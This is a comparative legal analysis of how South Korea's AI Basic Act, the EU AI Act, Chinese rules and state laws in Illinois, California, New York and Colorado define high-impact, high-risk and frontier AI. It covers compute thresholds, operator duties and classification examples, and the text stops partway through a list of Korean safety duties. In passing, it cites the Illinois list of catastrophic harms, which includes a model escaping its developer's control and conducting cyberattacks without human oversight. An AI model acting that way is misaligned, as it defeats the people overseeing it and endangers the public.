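# How Korean, EU, Chinese and US State Laws Define High-Impact AI, and Whether the Definitions Cover Frontier Models

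## Regulating uses and regulating models

South Korea and the European Union both use "high-impact" as a legal term, but with different meanings. In Korea, high-impact AI means AI systems in listed sensitive areas that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. A program that screens loan applications can qualify, however simple its technology. The EU calls such a program "high-risk". In EU law, "high-impact capabilities" are abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which can do tasks as varied as drafting a contract, debugging a program and translating a poem.

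Korean lawmakers also used "high-risk" until November 2024, when a National Assembly committee merged nineteen bills into one and changed the term to "high-impact". *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a law professor's history of the Korean Act, traces the new term to a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025.

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect in January 2026. China has no single AI law, and its regulators issue separate rules for particular kinds of online service. In the United States, the rules come mainly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most powerful models, and Colorado has one on automated decisions about consumers.

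### What a legal definition does

An AI law has to specify an object (a system, model, service or company), a trigger that brings the object under the law, a person who owes duties, and the duties themselves. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, the object is a foundation model, meaning a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The trigger is training that uses more than 10^26 operations. The developer who trained the model or started to train it owes the duties, which include publishing a report on each new model and notifying the state of serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

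Changing any one of these choices changes what a law covers. Illinois reserves its strictest requirements, such as a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company with less revenue that trained an identical model would have to report incidents, but it would not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit.

### Systems and models

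A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, learned in training and used to turn inputs into outputs. An AI system is the product built around a model, with an interface, instructions, filters and often access to other software. Thousands of systems can use the same model, and a system can switch models without its users noticing.

The distinction matters most for AI agents, which operate a computer on a user's behalf. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) notes that products such as OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw are systems that may or may not run on a frontier model, and concludes that rules for models will not cover them. This is right for a company that only built software around someone else's model, but too strong where a frontier model does the damage. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm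 from a model combined with other software only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

Korean law blurs the distinction between regulating uses and regulating models. Its safety duties for very large AI depend on training compute, which is a property of a model, but they apply to AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025). The difference matters to industry because a company that sells a general model often cannot know which of its customers will use it to judge job applicants. In October 2025 the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, urged the Korean government to apply its high-impact duties to systems, not models, according to Park.

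### Developers and deployers

A developer, which EU law calls a "provider", trains a model or places it on the market. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work, as a bank does when it scores borrowers with software it bought. The EU AI Act gives them different duties. For example, providers have to work out whether their systems are high-risk, and certain deployers have to assess a system's effect on people's rights.

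"Deploy" has different meanings in the Illinois Act and the EU AI Act. In the Illinois Act, to deploy a frontier model means to make it available to third parties, so the company that deploys it is the developer. A bank that subscribes to the model and uses it to score borrowers is therefore a deployer under the EU AI Act but not under the Illinois Act.

Korea's Act puts everyone in the AI business into a single category, the "AI business operator", which has two types. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Korean law firm's guide, translates these as "AI developer", a company that develops and provides AI, and "AI deployer", a company that provides products or services built on a developer's AI. The guide gives the example of a company that develops its own generative AI and offers loan screening with it, which makes the company both. The Korean "deployer" is therefore a seller, and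 the Act places no obligations on users, meaning those who receive AI products or services.

An employer that buys software to sort CVs is a deployer with legal duties in the EU, but in Korea, on the science ministry's reading, it is a user whom the software company must protect. The job applicants, who stand to lose most, are neither operators nor users under the Korean Act. Park thinks this places responsibility on the wrong party, since the employer often has more control over how the tool works in practice than its supplier does. Park advised the ministry against the EU model in 2021 and later helped draft proposals to amend the Act, so is not a neutral observer. However, Shin & Kim, who do not share Park's objections to the Act, interpret "user" the same way.

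### Why some laws look at the use and others at the model

The argument for classifying AI by use is that most AI is harmless and the harm depends on the setting, so the law should concentrate on hiring, benefits, credit and similar settings. The European Commission argues on its *AI Act* page that most systems pose little or no risk, but that it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, so a person turned down for a job or a public benefit may struggle to show unfair treatment. Other governments share the premise without copying the EU's law. Park quotes Singapore's 2023 strategy, which contrasts AI that improves a video game with AI that helps a manager choose whom to hire, and India's 2025 guidelines, which favour governing applications through existing regulators over regulating the technology itself.

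Laws that classify AI by use can still assign the wrong duties. Park objects that the EU and Korean approach imposes the same set of duties on very different uses, so systems whose real danger is physical must meet fairness standards, and systems whose real danger is discrimination must meet safety requirements. On this view, each sector's own regulator should write the rules.

The argument for classifying by model is that a list of uses cannot keep up with a general-purpose technology. Frontier models acquire abilities that their developers did not plan, which Sexton gives as a reason to regulate the models directly. In spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their newest models to selected organisations because the models were so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. This concern did not depend on the models being used in a bank or a hospital. The same is true of the harms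 on the Illinois list, which are expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime conducted without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

This approach also leaves gaps. The findings in a separate Illinois bill, not the one that became law, acknowledge that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation. Sexton adds that harms such as discrimination, scams and fake intimate images don't require a frontier model, and argues for regulating both models and uses.

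The approaches apply at different points in a supply chain, such as one in which a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, a software firm builds a loan-screening tool on it, and a bank adopts the tool.

- In the EU, all three owe duties: the developer for the model, the software firm as provider of a high-risk system, and the bank as its deployer.
- In Illinois, only the developer owes anything under the frontier law, whatever the tool does to borrowers.
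- In Colorado, the size of the model is irrelevant. What counts is whether the tool materially influences a consequential decision about a consumer, and a loan is an obvious candidate.
- In China, the rules on generative AI concern services offered to the public, so a tool that only the bank's staff can use would fall outside them.

### What training compute means

Most laws that classify AI by model use training compute as the test, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a decimal point.

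The thresholds in these laws are total numbers of operations (FLOP), but many readers take them for speeds. The confusion comes from FLOPS, with a capital S, which means operations per second. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, writes "10²⁶ FLOPs", where the small s is only a plural. If the thresholds were speeds, they would cover no one, because no computer runs at 10²⁶ operations per second. A cluster of chips that sustains 10¹⁹ operations per second reaches a total of 10²⁶ in about 116 days. A cluster ten times as fast gets there in under twelve days, and both resulting models count the same under the law.

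Plain-text copies of statutes tend to lose the superscript in 10^26 and print "1026", which is too small by a factor of about 10^23. A model's training compute can also grow after the first training run ends. Illinois counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations exceeds the 10^26 threshold if its developer then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning.

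The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations of training compute, a tenth of the 10^26 used in Korea's law and the three American frontier laws. It is disputed whether any such threshold reflects how dangerous a model is.

### When a foreign developer falls under these laws

These laws generally apply to any developer that offers its product in the territory or affects people there, wherever its offices are. The EU AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that put systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, and in some cases to foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. China's rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including services from abroad.

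Korea's Act extends to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, as Anguk Law Offices in Seoul explain. Larger foreign companies without a Korean office must also appoint a local representative. A company has to do so if it passes any one of these marks:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
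- an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

A foreign company fined for ignoring an order from the ministry also needs a representative. The thresholds determine only who needs a representative, so a smaller foreign company still has the Act's other duties.

US state laws can also apply to companies based in other states. Illinois requires a large frontier developer to keep a current disclosure statement on file with the state if it builds, releases or runs a frontier model even partly in Illinois, so the rule covers a Californian company with customers in Chicago. Because the leading developers sell everywhere, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard.

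### The laws and their dates

The EU's first bans on particular AI practices took effect in February 2025, but an amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A loan-screening tool therefore already counts as high-risk, but the high-risk duties will not apply to it until December 2027. The amendment did not change the August 2025 start date of the rules for general-purpose models.

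Korea's Act has applied since 22 January 2026, but the science ministry is delaying investigations and fines for at least a year, except in grave cases such as loss of life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The Illinois General Assembly set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

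Colorado's start date is the least certain. Governor Jared Polis signed the new statute on 14 May 2026 to replace a broader one that never took effect. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the new statute starts on 1 January 2027, provided the Attorney General has finished the accompanying rules by then. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it further, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

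| Law | Object | Main trigger | Date in force | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: uses | AI system | A banned practice, or use in a listed product or sensitive area | Bans: February 2025, with one more in December 2026. High-risk duties: 2 December 2027 (listed areas) and 2 August 2028 (products) | Mainly national authorities |
| EU AI Act: models | General-purpose AI model | General-purpose ability; extra duties for high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025 | EU AI Office |
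| Korea: AI Basic Act | AI system | Listed area with a possible significant effect; separately, generative AI, and very large AI from 10^26 operations | 22 January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| China: rules on online services | Online service | Type of service: algorithmic recommendation, deep synthesis (such as deepfakes), generative AI, AI-generated content | 1 March 2022, 10 January 2023, 15 August 2023 and 1 September 2025, respectively | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries |
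| California: SB 53 | Frontier model and its developer | More than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General |
| New York: RAISE Act | Frontier model and its developer | As in California | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Frontier model and its developer | As in California | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General, with the state emergency management agency |
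| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Automated decision-making technology | Material influence on a consequential decision about a consumer | 1 January 2027, if the state's rules are ready | Attorney General |

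## High-risk systems in the EU AI Act and in Colorado's repealed law

An AI system can become high-risk under the EU AI Act by two routes, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. Article 6(2) covers AI for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, credit and policing. Colorado's 2024 AI law also used the term "high-risk", but it had only a list of sensitive decisions and no product route. The legislature repealed the law in 2026, before it applied.

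Much of the detail on the EU comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May 2026, three months after the Act's deadline. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. Secure Privacy expects national regulators to start from the Commission's interpretation anyway.

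### AI in regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale (a "third-party conformity assessment"). For example, software that reads scans for signs of cancer can itself be a medical device, so it is high-risk if the medical device rules require an outside assessment.

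The Digital Omnibus rewrote the definition of "safety component". According to its recitals (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the 2024 wording was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI used only for user assistance, better performance, convenience, automation or quality control unrelated to safety does not count.

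The narrowing is limited because a component still qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. The 2024 Act already contained that test, and the Omnibus gives it priority over the new exclusions. An AI feature that calculates the dose for an infusion pump therefore qualifies, even if the manufacturer sells it as a convenience for nurses, while one that dims the pump's screen to save power does not.

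Other changes to the product route may matter more in practice. If a product needs an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as possible radio interference, the AI inside it is no longer high-risk. The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. AI that stops an industrial press when a hand comes near is still high-risk, but its maker will have to follow machinery law instead. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into that law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

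Medical devices remain in Section A, where the Act's duties apply directly. But the Commission can lift duties that duplicate equally strict product rules, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

### The list of uses

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Korea's list of high-impact areas is similar. Annex III covers only particular uses within each area, so a system is not high-risk merely because it is used in one of them. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can add uses without new legislation if they meet conditions in the Act.

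Small differences in what a system does can change its classification. A program that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that assesses only companies' balance sheets is not. The European Commission would exclude the second program even when a company's owner personally backs the loan, because the company receives the credit. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is not a remote identification system, but it becomes one if it also checks the face against a police database.

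Classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider intends, as shown in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A CV-ranking product is therefore high-risk from the day it goes on the market, even if nobody has bought it. It remains high-risk even if an employer insists that a person makes every final decision, because its purpose is the same. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense for oversight to exempt a system from the category.

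### The exemption and the profiling rule

A system with a listed use can still escape the category under Article 6(3), if it poses no significant risk of harm. It has to meet one of four conditions, which the Commission's draft illustrates with examples:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling job interviews.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in a completed document.
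- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the original human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. An audit of anonymised hiring records for signs of bias would qualify.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment, as when it finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim.

The Commission reads the conditions narrowly. A provider whose system meets none of them cannot argue separately that the risk is low. The conditions all concern whether the system materially influences the outcome of a decision. Software that writes a job description from qualifications that a human recruiter has chosen is exempt, but software that chooses the qualifications is not, because it helps determine who can get the job. Similarly, software for visa offices is exempt if it sorts documents into fixed folders, but not if it labels them "useful" or "less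 useful".

Providers cannot avoid high-risk classification just by splitting a product into modules, because the Commission treats AI components that together influence an individual decision as one system. It takes the same approach to AI agents that work through linked actions.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their work performance, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, since it involves no judgement about them. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring may qualify for the exemption, but it remains high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling. Since most tools that score or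 rank people also evaluate them, the exemption is useful mainly for software that handles documents, calendars and statistics.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. Before the product goes on the market, they must write down their reasons and register the product in a public EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the requirement. Regulators can ask for the reasoning, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. A job applicant is unlikely to notice a wrong classification, so catching one depends heavily on regulators having the staff to check.

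### The duties and the new dates

*High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists risk management, data quality, technical documentation and logging among the requirements. High-risk systems must also come with adequate instructions, allow human oversight, and be accurate and secure. The provider must run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment, which it carries out itself for most listed uses. Deployers, who have fewer duties, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them.

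The Omnibus postponed all this to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products because the technical standards and support that companies need to comply were late. Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

The delay also exempts more systems. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the Omnibus moved that cut-off along with the start date. A CV-ranking product launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years if its maker doesn't change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

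### A recruiter, a chatbot and 200 CVs

Suppose a recruiter at a German company pastes 200 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the ten best candidates for a sales job. Assume the high-risk duties already apply and no grace period covers the chatbot.

Using a chatbot to rank job applicants by their CVs clearly falls under Annex III, which includes AI for analysing and filtering job applications and for evaluating candidates. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that gives recruiters a "top 5", which they may override. No exemption is available, because the ranking influences who gets an interview and judging people's suitability from their CVs is profiling. Who counts as the provider, and so bears the heavier duties, depends on what the chatbot's maker has told its customers.

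If the maker presents the chatbot as an assistant for any kind of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. The chatbot itself is then high-risk, its maker is the provider, and the recruiter's company is a deployer. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service would not be enough to exclude that use if the maker's website advertises help with screening applicants.

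But if the maker clearly rules out such uses in all its materials, the chatbot is not high-risk when it goes on sale. Under Article 25(1), however, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations, and the article expressly includes general-purpose systems. The recruiter's company would become the provider and would have to produce technical documentation, manage risks and assess conformity for a system that it did not build and cannot inspect.

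The original maker must normally help a new provider with documentation, known failure modes and technical access. This duty does not apply if the maker clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, so a company that makes that change anyway cannot rely on the duty, even though it needs the help most. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to have a written agreement on information and access, but a maker that forbids the use has little reason to sign one.

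It is unclear whether typing a request into a chatbot "modifies the intended purpose". The Act defines intended purpose by the provider's materials, which a recruiter's prompt does not alter. The prompt could instead count as misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose. But the reference to general-purpose systems would have little effect if putting them to a new use never counted as modifying their purpose. A company policy telling all recruiters to screen applicants this way looks much more like a change of purpose than one recruiter's experiment does. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should give more detail.

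The recruiter's company could avoid a provider's duties by buying a CV-screening product, because the seller would be the provider. If an applicant uses the same chatbot to tailor a CV to the job, no one has high-risk duties, because the employer does not control that use.

The regulator also depends on who the provider is. Since the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as is true of the best-known chatbots. A recruiter's company that became a provider by changing the purpose of one of these chatbots would probably answer to a national authority instead.

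### Colorado's 2024 law and its repeal

Colorado's first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, classified a system as high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on the cost or terms of these. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome.

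The definition was broad because an output only had to be capable of altering the outcome. A score that a loan officer read and ignored could have been enough to make a system high-risk. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and most deployers had to carry out impact assessments.

Governor Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but urged legislators to revise it. They later postponed its start from February to June 2026. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more consumer protection and companies worried about the cost. Many in the technology industry warned that firms would avoid doing business in the state.

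The Colorado statute also faced federal opposition. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 on state AI laws singled it out as "excessive State regulation", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In April 2026 xAI challenged the statute in federal court as unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, in May. The lawsuit probably hastened the repeal, but legislators had been looking for a compromise since long before it was filed. The case continued after the repeal, so the new law's start date is not yet certain.

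### The new test: "materially influence"

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the term "high-risk". It covers "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The technology need not be AI in any strict sense, so a simple scoring formula could qualify. The bill exempts calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets without machine learning, as well as tools that people use only to summarise, organise or translate information for human review.

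The law's duties apply to ADMT used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

As written, this is narrower than the 2024 test, because the output must now affect the outcome, not merely be capable of affecting it. A loan officer who ignores a score has a better argument that the law does not apply. The list that follows weakens that argument, because it could mean that ranking applicants itself affects the outcome, even if a person then reads every file. The Attorney General may issue rules on this, including presumptions and examples, and those rules will determine how much narrower the new test is.

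The duties changed more than the definition did. The new statute imposes no general duty of care against discrimination and requires no impact assessments. Developers must give deployers documents on intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must notify people before using the technology. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then ask the deployer to correct wrong data and to provide a human review, though the deployer must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

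Existing discrimination law still applies. Courts will divide fault between developer and deployer, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that contracts can no longer shield either from liability for its own discrimination through ADMT. Enforcement of the new duties may be weak. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one position.

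The lists in the EU and Colorado overlap most on hiring and lending. They differ more than the shared history of the term "high-risk" would suggest:

| Use | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | Covered if it materially influences the decision |
| Targeting job advertisements at particular people | High-risk if it profiles them or affects access to jobs | Not covered, because advertising is excluded |
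| Ranking self-employed plumbers for customers | High-risk, on the Commission's reading | Not covered as employment, which must involve an employer and employee |
| Screening tenants for a private landlord | Not listed, unless the tool scores creditworthiness | Covered |
| Pricing car insurance | Not listed; only life and health insurance are | Insurance is covered, but insurers under the state's separate algorithm rules count as compliant |
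| AI in a medical device | High-risk if the device needs an outside assessment | Exempt if the device is under Food and Drug Administration oversight |

Colorado's law would also treat the recruiter with 200 CVs differently. It exempts chatbots that answer questions and generate content if no one markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits such use. A recruiter who asks for a ranking to choose whom to interview intends that use, so the exemption probably does not apply. The recruiter's company is then a deployer and must notify applicants and explain rejections. Unlike in the EU, it does not become a developer, because the statute excludes companies that adapt a tool only for internal purposes. A chatbot maker that never offered its product for hiring has no documents to hand over.

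### Models with no fixed use

A use-based category works well once someone has put a model to an identifiable use, however small or old the model is.

The classification of a general-purpose model, however, depends largely on what its maker writes about it. Two companies could sell assistants with identical weights, and under the Commission's draft one would be high-risk and the other not, because only the second had consistently ruled out hiring and credit decisions. Either company could change its product's status by rewriting its website and contracts, without changing the model. The Commission requires these exclusions to be consistent, which makes this harder to do in bad faith, and a maker that really does exclude these uses may prevent some harm.

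The high-risk category also leaves out dangerous abilities that are not tied to a listed use. Annex III includes AI safety components in the running of water and electricity supplies, so a system that controls pressure at a waterworks can be high-risk. A model might also be able to help someone hack into the same waterworks, but that ability does not make it high-risk. Colorado's law would not have covered such a model at all, because no one is making a decision about a consumer. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems do have to consider foreseeable misuse, so the provider of a general chatbot that counts as high-risk might have to consider hacking. It would be strange, though, if the provider had to do so only because its advertising had not ruled out using the chatbot to screen job applicants. The EU's separate duties on model developers start from a model's capabilities instead.

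AI agents create a further difficulty because their use may not be fixed until they are already working. A manager might tell a general-purpose agent to have a new warehouse staffed by March, and the agent might decide to collect applications and rank them. The Commission's draft counts an agent's linked actions together if they serve an intended high-risk purpose. It is unclear whether these actions would, because the maker may have ruled out hiring and the manager never asked for a ranking, although recruitment was plainly part of the job. The maker's intentions would have mattered less under Colorado's law, since the ranking influenced who got work. But the employer would have had to notify applicants before using the agent to rank them, which it could do only if it knew in advance that the agent would do so.

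## High-impact and high-performance AI in Korea

Articles 33 to 35 of Korea's AI Basic Act cover high-impact AI, a category based on how a system is used. Article 32 sets safety duties for "high-performance" AI, a category based mainly on training compute. A system can fall into both categories and carry both sets of duties, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out.

The Act leaves most of the detail to an enforcement decree, ministerial notices and guidelines, in descending order of rank. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's account of the drafts, describes the guidelines as non-binding. But according to Park, the ministry used the guidelines and the decree to narrow the Act's scope without amending it.

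### The definition of high-impact AI

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the law as passed. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) defines high-impact AI as systems that "have the potential to significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights" and that operate in a listed area. An AI toy that could injure a child meets the first condition but does not qualify, because toys are not on the list.

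Translations differ on the first part. Park and the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee both include systems that "pose" a risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights. This wording, which CSET's translation omits, makes the test easier to meet.

The list has ten named areas, and an eleventh item lets the government add more by decree. One of the ten is open-ended. It covers judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments". The ministry's guideline of January 2026 reads most of the areas narrowly, as Park's summary of it shows:

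| Area in the Act | What the ministry's guideline counts |
|---|---|
| Energy and drinking water (two areas) | Fully automated supply |
| Health care services | Services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene |
| Medical devices | Devices in the highest risk class, Level 4 |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain facilities |
| Biometric data in criminal investigations | Certain uses |
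| Judgements about individuals | Fully automated hiring, and certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
| Transport | Self-driving cars from Level 4 up, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, and certain facilities and systems |
| Government decisions | Certain fully automated decisions on eligibility, ranking or cost |
| Student assessment | Level tests, student records and exams in primary and secondary schools |

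The decree adds criteria for judging how serious a system's effects are, including the severity and frequency of the risk and its effect on fundamental rights. Full automation is not among these criteria, but the guideline uses it to exclude most systems that leave the decision to a person. A tool that ranks CVs for a recruiter is therefore probably not high-impact in Korea as long as the recruiter really decides, although it is high-risk in the EU.

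In January 2026 the ministry said that few uses met the definition apart from Level 4 self-driving cars, which need no driver ready to take over, and that the rules were aimed at future risks. But the decree exempts operators of self-driving cars from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with the laws of their own sector. It does the same for digital medical products, nuclear power facilities and self-navigating ships.

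### Asking the ministry for a ruling

Under Article 33, a company must review whether its AI is high-impact before it provides the AI or a product using it. If it is unsure, it may ask the science minister to confirm the classification, and the minister can set up a specialised committee for advice. The ministry must answer within 30 days, according to a report on the November 2025 draft decree in the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily. Since July 2026, companies can also ask the government to confirm that something is an AI product for public procurement, but this separate procedure does not determine whether the product is high-impact.

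The procedure would help most with the many borderline cases. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told a Seoul seminar in November 2026 that companies could not tell whether the category includes AI that prices insurance, trades shares automatically or handles personnel matters other than hiring (Kim Dong-won, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 2026). If an employee consults an AI score before deciding on a loan, someone has to work out how much the score affected the decision. Kang asked for a definition that lets companies predict which uses count, not for all of these to be included. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that might harm consumers but are not high-impact.

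### Who is an operator, and the bank that builds its own AI

The duties fall on operators (developers and sellers of AI), not on users. A shop that connects an outside language model to its customer service chatbot is an operator, but a shop whose staff use a chatbot to summarise internal documents is not an operator for that reason alone. Both examples come from *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* by the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026).

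A bank that develops its own loan-screening AI is harder to classify. Kang warned that it could argue it is neither a developer that "provides" AI nor a seller of AI services, because it offers customers loans, not AI. It could then conclude that it need not tell applicants that AI assessed them, and applicants who don't know this have little chance of challenging the result.

The ministry's guideline partly supports the bank. According to Park, it excludes from the second type of operator companies that use AI internally to develop their own products and companies that provide "the outcomes generated by use of AI". A loan decision looks very much like such an outcome. Kang did not claim that in-house AI is exempt, and wants the government to rule that argument out.

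The Federation of Korean Industries, a business group, has the opposite complaint. In October 2026 it asked for nineteen changes to the Act, objecting that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI offered to customers, according to Park Dong-hae (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*. The federation and Kang cannot both be right about what the Act now requires, which suggests that the Act needs to define "provide".

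### The duties for high-impact AI

Article 34 requires an operator that provides high-impact AI, or a product using it, to:

- make and run a risk management plan;
- make and carry out a plan for explaining the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as this is technically feasible;
- make and run a plan for protecting users;
- assign people to manage and oversee the AI;
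- keep documents that prove it has done these things.

The ministry divides this work between the two types of operator. Developers document how the system reaches its outputs and summarise the training data, while sellers carry out the explanation plan. Both manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. The November 2025 draft also required operators to publish their main measures, apart from trade secrets.

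Park points out that developers cannot easily do all of this. The guideline expects them to monitor a system after release and respond to problems, but a hospital or employer may be running it. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download may not know who its customers are.

Article 31 also requires companies to tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI. The decree allows them to do this in a contract, a manual, the packaging or the terms of use. Since the user of a hiring tool is the employer, a clause in the sales contract could satisfy the Act without any applicant learning that the tool uses AI.

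Only Article 35 directly protects the people the AI affects. Operators are to "endeavor" to assess a product's impact on fundamental rights before providing it, and public bodies must give priority to assessed products. The ministry cannot order a company to do the assessment or fine it for skipping one. In its guideline, the ministry also recommends that operators consider affected people when their users are businesses, but Park doubts that the wording of the Act supports this.

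### High-performance AI: the safety duties

Article 32 applies to an AI system whose "cumulative amount of computation for learning" is "equal to or greater than" a standard set by decree. The decree sets the standard at 10^26 operations. A system trained with exactly 10^26 operations would therefore count in Korea but not in California, New York or Illinois, where the total must exceed that figure, though this difference will hardly ever matter in practice.

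According to Park, the Act's decree sets two conditions in addition to the compute threshold, so a system must meet all three. The system must use state-of-the-art AI technology, and its risks must be ones that could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Baker Botts' summary of the draft notice had suggested that the government could also designate systems below the threshold, but the decree as Park describes it contains no such alternative.

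The two extra conditions could exclude many models. The Act itself mentions only compute. The government added both conditions, and neither has a numerical threshold. A developer could argue that a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 no longer uses state-of-the-art technology, or that its risks are serious but not broad. The decree might also release older models from the duties as the technology advances, even if many people still use them.

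The Korean definition is wider than the American ones in another respect, because it covers AI systems in general, not only foundation models. A system trained with 10^26 operations for a single purpose, such as driving a car, could therefore be subject to safety duties in Korea but not under the American frontier laws.

An operator covered by Article 32 has three duties:

- It must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle.
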